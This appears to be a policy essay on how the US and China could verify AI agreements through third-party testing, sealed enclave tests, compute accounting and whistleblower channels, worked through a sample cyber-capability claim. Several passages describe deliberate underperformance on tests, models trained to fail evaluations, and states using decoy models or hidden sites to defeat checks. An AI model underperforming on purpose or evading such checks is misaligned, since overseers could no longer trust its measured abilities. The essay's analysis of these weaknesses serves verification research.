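The strongest American models have private weights, so outsiders can examine them closely only if the developer agrees. Governments have done some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024, and a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The pilot used two members' test software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (no relation to the company). Sharing software removes one source of disagreement, because each team gives the model the same tools and scores it the same way. But these governments are on good terms, and neither exercise had to deal with a host that might be lying.

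Private testers have had deeper access to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Two rival states could use the same arrangement. The state making a claim could redact its secrets, and the tester would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

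METR has also reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR saw beyond the public text, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on how they differ.

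On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

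A right to delay the tester's report would be a bigger problem between states than it is for a company. Frontier models improve so fast that a report delayed by six months might describe an outdated model. A treaty would need a fixed deadline, after which the tester could release at least its verdict.

### China's testers and a Chinese proposal

China has no counterpart to America's CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. According to the Asia Society, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of the stronger testers is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has testing skills, but it is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

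China has an official list of what to test for. Its national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, with a scheme for grading risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. American officials worry about most of the same dangers, so the two sides could start by comparing definitions.

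The Asia Society identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. CAISI knows how to test frontier models, but developers work with it voluntarily and it can't stop a release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations, although its joint report on Kimi K3 appeared the following month. China's internet regulator can stop a release because generative AI services must pass its security assessments, but it deals mainly with online content and data. Chinese testers also appear to have weaker ties to AI laboratories than CAISI does, and no comparable arrangements for testing under classified conditions.

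Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China and the United States should build verification systems without waiting until they trust each other. Dong calls for third parties to run tests that others can repeat, for tamper-evident records of which model ran, and for cryptographic proofs that don't expose the weights. Scientists from both countries, Europe and Singapore would decide together which abilities to test.

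Dong objects to the current system because American institutions set the standards for American products and developers choose who gets access. From Beijing's point of view, Dong writes, evaluations built on closed American models can't be separated from the interests of the companies that own them. The proposal is close to what American researchers want and includes the same comparison with Cold War arms control. But it comes from an academic, and it leaves out who would run the tests and whether they would cover models that a state keeps secret.

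Even a sincere request for access to a model can sound like an attempt at espionage. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it. The Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily hear this argument as a demand for American technology.

### What a joint test teaches the other side

Bucknall and colleagues examine which technical work on AI safety rivals can share without undue risk. They consider four dangers: the work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than the state sharing it, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. On this basis, they judge that it is easier to share research on verification methods and write common protocols than to share infrastructure and evaluations.

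Evaluations do badly partly because the methods used to elicit a model's capabilities can also make it more capable, a problem that applies directly to a test between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks when researchers discovered it. A tester with better methods than the prover's own engineers would teach them how to get more out of their model. The tester could keep those methods hidden inside an enclave, but then the prover couldn't check that the test was fair.

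The questions can be dangerous too. A good set of questions about pathogens or nuclear weapons reveals what its writers know, and a scoring system gives a weapons programme a standard to work towards. Since April 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting, according to the Asia Society. An executive order of June 2026 also classified the government's benchmark for advanced hacking ability, because the threshold itself might reveal something about American cyber operations. Washington would be reluctant to use either test on a Chinese model, even if that meant using a worse test.

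If visiting testers find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, their government learns how to misuse every public copy of the model. The obvious remedy is for the testers to tell the developer first, but an intelligence service might prefer to keep the finding secret.

Verification research is safer because it mostly confirms claims the prover has already made, without uncovering new abilities. But a partner could build a secret weakness into the equipment and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

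One proposal is to start evaluations with subjects that involve no military secrets, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. American and Chinese testers could also share their knowledge of languages and culture, since neither side's is complete. This would give the teams practice working together, but it would not help either government judge a claim about cyberattacks or pathogens.

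### Whose testers?

The verifier would most readily believe its own institute. CAISI has the skills to test a Chinese model rigorously, and Washington would trust the result. But CAISI is also the tester Beijing would least like to admit, because anything its staff learned could reach American intelligence. Reciprocal visits would give each side something to lose if it abused its access. The two countries would have to give their visitors similar powers, however, and at present the United States has a testing office while China has a network of institutions.

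A neutral state would be less threatening to the prover. Singapore is a plausible candidate, because its institute has already tested a Gemini model with secret questions and one of its organisations built software for the international network. Britain's institute is a weaker candidate, because it has published joint results with CAISI on a Chinese model and Beijing would hardly see it as neutral. Any neutral tester would also need enough skill to overcome the prover's attempts to understate its model's capabilities, and would have to protect the secrets of two much larger powers while both tried to spy on it.

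An international secretariat could employ experts from both sides and gain experience over many tests, as the test-ban organisation in Vienna has. The two sides would dispute its location and leadership. Xi Jinping has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and Washington is unlikely to send its test questions there. A secretariat would take years to set up. The Asia Society expects one or two years of talks to produce a looser arrangement of expert channels with political oversight, starting with dangers both sides already recognise.

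The three options can be combined. Brundage and colleagues propose having several independently chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, carry out an AAL-4 audit. Rival states could each send their own testers to the same guarded site, while a neutral office kept the records and ruled on complaints. Each government would then hear the result from people it trusts. But the prover would have to let its rival's experts into the site, so the rules on what they could take away would matter more than the choice of referee.

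### A tester sees what the prover shows

The strongest objection to third-party testing is that a tester admitted by consent depends on its host. The state being tested chooses which model, records and engineers the tester sees, and a state with a secret model will show the tester a different one. The AALs partly reflect this weakness, since undisclosed training runs escape detection at the first two levels, the only ones Brundage and colleagues thought achievable by 2026.

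One argument for repeated testing is that lying gets harder with each visit. A false account has to agree with chip records, power bills, training logs and staff members' memories, and returning testers can compare this year's answers with last year's. Suppose 40 people know about a hidden model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away in an interview. If the testers interview them all once, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. After four rounds it is about 80 per cent.

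By the same calculation, if a state confined the secret to five people, four rounds of interviews would have only an 18 per cent chance of exposing it. The state could also send those five away before the visitors arrived. Limiting the secret to so few people is realistic for a copy of a model running on a few machines, but much less so for a frontier training run, which needs many engineers and chips. Interviews are therefore better at exposing large secret projects than small ones.

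States can also punish whistleblowers more severely than companies can. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers who report unrecorded computing. An employee who reports a company to an auditor may lose a job, but an engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret military model could be charged with espionage. A government could promise in a treaty to protect whistleblowers, but they would have to trust the same government they had exposed.

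A refusal to give testers access is also hard to interpret. In financial auditing, if a company withholds records without a good reason, the auditor counts that against the company in its report, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. But American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Two rival states would do better to agree beforehand on which rooms and records the testers may never see, so that a refusal to open anything else would be some evidence against the state that refused.

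## The three approaches applied to one claim

Suppose the United States and China each tell the other, "No model we operate solves more than 10 per cent of an agreed set of hard cyber tasks." Each government is then both prover and verifier. Compute accounting, an enclave test and third-party testing would each check a different part of this claim, so the two sides would need to combine them.

### Making the claim testable

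"Operate" has to include models that a company or ministry uses only internally, and "solves" needs an agreed number of attempts, set of tools and time limit. "Hard" has to mean harder than the tests in use today. On the browser-attack tasks that American and British testers used in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the top American models averaged 76 per cent, so both states' claims would be false if "hard" meant tasks like these.

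Agreeing on the tasks is awkward, because neither side may see the questions that its own models will face. The two sides could agree on rules for writing the tasks, and each write 200 for the other's models. Each would then be tempted to write easy tasks, so that its rival's models scored above the limit. To prevent this, they could run both sets on the same published model inside a sealed machine, and accept the tasks only if the model scored about the same on each set.

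The pass mark has to be well below 20 tasks out of 200, because a model with a true success rate slightly above 10 per cent will sometimes solve fewer than 20 by chance. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 10 per cent, the verifier can accept at most 12 solved tasks. The prover's own engineers might also be able to get a higher score from the model than the testers did. If they could raise its score by 40 per cent, as in the experiment with hacking agents, the testers would have to show that the rate in their own tests was below 0.10 ÷ 1.4, or 7.1 per cent, and the pass mark would fall to 8.

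An honest state could easily fail this test. A state whose model solved 6 per cent of such tasks when the testers ran it would fail about 85 per cent of the time. A test ten times as long would lower the failure rate to roughly a third, but someone would have to write 2,000 hard tasks.

### What each approach shows alone

Compute accounting can show how much computing a state could have used to train a model that nobody has tested, but it can't measure a success rate. Suppose that every known model above the 10 per cent limit took at least 10^25 operations to train, and that a state has 10^24 operations it can't explain. The state probably hasn't trained such a model in secret with today's methods. If methods became six times as efficient each year, 10^24 operations would be enough after about 15 months.

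An enclave test produces the number in the claim, but only for the model loaded into the enclave. Third-party testers can ask what other models exist, and they are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. The two approaches complement each other more than the table shows, since someone has to write the enclave's tasks and testers need a secure place to work.

| | Compute accounting | Enclave test | Third-party testing |
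|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | How much work the known chips could have done | That one particular model scored below the pass mark | That skilled testers got no more out of the models they saw, and that records and staff agree |
| What it exposes | Where the chips are, how many there are and how busy they are | A score, plus some answers if the testers need to adjust their prompts | Internal records, and each side's testing methods |
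| Whom each side must trust | Inspectors and the makers of the meters | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The testers, and the host's choice of what to show them |
| What it misses | Ability, efficient training methods, small hidden sites | Every other model, deliberate underperformance, later improvement | Models that the host conceals |
| How ready it is | Chip counts and satellite estimates are usable now; power meters can't yet rule out hidden work | Works between friendly organisations, but not against a hostile state | Common among allies and companies; audits fit for a treaty unlikely before late 2027 |

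Readiness also varies within each column. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection of chips as established but invasive. It rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and intrusive mainly during setup. Audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer are still novel.

A more optimistic article in Lawfare argues that private computation would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. The mathematics supports this, but current chips don't protect those secrets well enough from the state that holds the machine.

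### Five steps in order

1. Each state declares its AI chips and their locations, and the other inspects them. Both then know how much computing the claim has to cover. Chips at undeclared sites remain outside it.

2. Each state hands over a hash of every model on those chips that took more than an agreed amount of compute to train. It can no longer build a weak model specially for the test. Models below the cutoff escape.

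3. The two sides produce a random number together, and the number selects which models to test. Neither can steer the choice towards a convenient model, though a bad model may escape any single draw.

4. The selected models go into a sealed, guarded test, which checks their hashes and runs the tasks. A measured score replaces the state's word. A developer may still have trained the model to fail.

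5. Network taps and random re-runs then check that the registered models are the ones answering questions at the declared sites. This catches a state that swaps in another model for everyday work, but can miss one that it uses rarely.

The steps have to come in this order. If a state registered its models after the draw, it could supply a harmless file under the selected name. If it knew the tasks before registering, it could train its models to fail them.

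The testers in step 4 would also need permission to train the selected model further inside the sealed site, so that refusals don't count as failures.

A state could undermine random selection by registering decoy models. Suppose it registers 20 models, one of which breaks the limit, and the verifier tests five. The chance of selecting the bad one is 25 per cent, or 68 per cent over a year (1 − 0.75⁴) with a fresh draw every quarter. If the state adds 180 worthless models to the register, the yearly chance falls to about 10 per cent. The verifier could counter this by making each model's chance of selection proportional to the compute used to train it. A decoy would then need as much training compute as a real model to be equally likely to be selected.

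### What the five steps miss

For this claim, the danger is a model that a state trains or improves at an undeclared site. If the state starts from a strong registered model, it might need far fewer chips than the original training required. A hidden copy of a registered model is not a serious problem, because the claim concerns ability and the verifier can test the original.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this gap to grow. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, monitors can still watch declared sites and track new chips, but hidden sites become impossible to find. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these focused more on controlling known sites than on finding unknown ones.

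A small model specialized for hacking and trained on a stronger model's answers might fall below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff would bring it into the register along with many harmless models, and testers would spend more of their time on those.

The later checks would detect only some of the improvements made after the test. They would reveal further training, which changes the hash, but not better tools and prompts, which leave it unchanged. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the two sides could approve models and also "scaffolds", the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. This would close much of the gap at declared sites, but developers change their scaffolds constantly, and each change would need approval. Repeating the test every few months would be easier, though it would leave the verifier uncertain between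 tests.

### Subgoals and layers

Several research groups have published combined designs, none of them written for this exact claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is the most useful for finding the weak point in a plan. It divides verification into four subgoals, which fit the cyber claim closely:

- Subgoal 1A is to check that declared work happened as described, which the re-runs do.
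- Subgoal 1B is to check that the declared models have the required properties, which the sealed test does.
- Subgoal 2A is to check that known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Subgoal 2B is to check that no large data centres or collections of chips are hidden.

A cheating state needs to defeat only one of the four subgoals, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them. Suppose the chance of catching a violation is 95 per cent for 1A, 90 for 1B, 80 for 2A and 20 for 2B. A sensible cheat would use a hidden site, where the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, and a perfect sealed test wouldn't change that. Adding an independent method that finds hidden sites 30 per cent of the time would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent.

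This is why the design has six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals, so that if one layer fails, the others can still cover them. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips, another network taps, and a third sensors such as power meters. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. By comparison, the network-tap design from Cankaya and colleagues addresses 1A and 2A and leaves hidden chips entirely to other methods.

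Baker and colleagues limit their design to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. The cyber claim is broader, because a finished model can attack a network from a few machines. Baker and colleagues think taps and on-chip features might also work for uses this small. Power meters probably would not, because the power used would fall within their margin of error.

Baker and colleagues give no overall price, but some of their figures show how widely the costs of the options vary. If existing chips had security flaws that nobody could repair, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Research grants for the FlexHEG tamper-proof hardware came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2–10 million for related mechanisms in 2025. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical layers until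 that research has advanced a good deal, but the layers that rely on people could start sooner.

### What existing hardware allows, and when

Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, methods improve quickly, and militaries use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover.

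The plan has two versions, one using the enclave features that some leading chips already have and the other using new devices attached to the network. In both, the prover's data centre produces commitments to its data, code and models. The two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together, the prover sends the committed files there, and the verifier runs secret tests on them. The plan would suit steps 2 to 5 of the cyber claim well.

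Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". They think engineers could design, build and install the network devices in as little as several months, but that new security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough machines. Work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checking.

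After the Oxford report, the Gemini tests of August 2026 showed that existing enclaves can keep both the weights and the questions private. But physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, which also became public after the report, weakened the case for the version that needs no new hardware. Harack and colleagues call for joint inspection and constant monitoring of the machines, and the attacks make those precautions essential. The estimate of several months covers only the devices, and negotiating a neutral site that two rivals would trust with their best models could easily take longer than building it.

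Institutions may take even longer to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that establishing AI bodies comparable to the nuclear ones may take "years or decades."

### A limit on compute instead of ability

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids most of the problems with testing because it doesn't depend on test scores. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would prohibit training any new model with even a third as many.

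No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10^21 8-bit operations a day. They would reach the lower threshold in nine days and the upper one in about two and a half years. MIRI gives the 2025 price of 16 H100s as roughly $500,000, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies.

The draft relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips until better technology is ready. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft is the only one of their eight proposals that requires states to gather their chips into monitored facilities. Where checks can't give enough assurance, the chips stay switched off and inspectors confirm that they remain off, which is far easier than verifying what a running chip is doing.

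The draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, which would slow the growth in what developers can train under any given compute limit. MIRI believes that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that verification could leak secrets. For the cyber claim, a halt would keep new large models from being added to the register, but it wouldn't show whether the existing ones were already above 10 per cent, as some would be on today's tests.

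### A paper from both sides

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has both Chinese and Western authors. The paper matters partly for that reason, because participants at the Berkeley workshop had found almost nobody in mainland China working on AI treaty verification.

The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that a rival can check, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The steps for verifying the cyber claim fall into roughly the same groups. Inspections and interviews are oversight, hashes and re-runs supply proof, and taps and sealed sites are infrastructure.

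Shih and colleagues are more cautious than MIRI about whether the mechanisms are ready. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with governments and industry. They also want research and development that both sides can trust.

A sensible first project would be to run all five steps on models with published weights, following the example of the 1988 joint nuclear experiment. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and such a rehearsal would fit that agenda.

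### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The state can leave entries out of the register in step 2, so the verifier needs sources the state doesn't control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection alongside hardware and software mechanisms, because employees can confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

An anonymous hotline would be of little use to an engineer whose government watches every phone and computer. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out. Employees would read their employer's declarations on a screen that neither side's guards could see, then tell the verifier whether the declarations matched what they knew. For the cyber claim, the main question would be whether the model they work on is in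 the register.

Many people could answer the question. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres, who might know about a hidden site. But a secret project will need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the engineering, so the method will probably become less effective as models become more worrying.

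Intelligence gathering has the advantage that the prover can't refuse it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) puts national technical means in a separate category because they require little or no access from the suspected state. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show roughly what chips and power supply a rival has and to make false declarations riskier, but they don't expect spies to reliably account for everything a rival's computers run.

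What spies find is also hard to use. A government that reveals its evidence may lose the source, and one that keeps it secret may fail to convince anyone, as with the American accusation about Lop Nur. Hacking could also expose the weights that the arrangement is meant to protect, because an intruder who gets far enough into a laboratory to check its register may be able to copy them. Spies would often help most by finding a location that inspectors could then visit. The MIRI draft provides for such inspections, which could follow up a secret tip with a chip count that both sides could discuss.

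### Why the leading state might refuse

Better verification helps a state that would accept limits if its rival did too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is also constrained. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. A reliable check on China would address that worry.

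It wouldn't persuade a government that wants to stay ahead. A shared limit on hacking ability would affect American models first, because they are better at hacking. A limit of 40 per cent on the browser tasks would force the top American models out of service but not Kimi K3. China would also learn from the register how many large models the United States had. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the leader has more to gain from winning and more to lose from letting a rival inspect it.

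But a lead may not last. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A leader that expects to lose its advantage can get better terms by negotiating before that happens, and it has reason to fear what its rival will do with equally strong models. If the United States waited until China had caught up to start building a verification system, it would go another year without full-scale checks, even by the Oxford group's shortest estimate.
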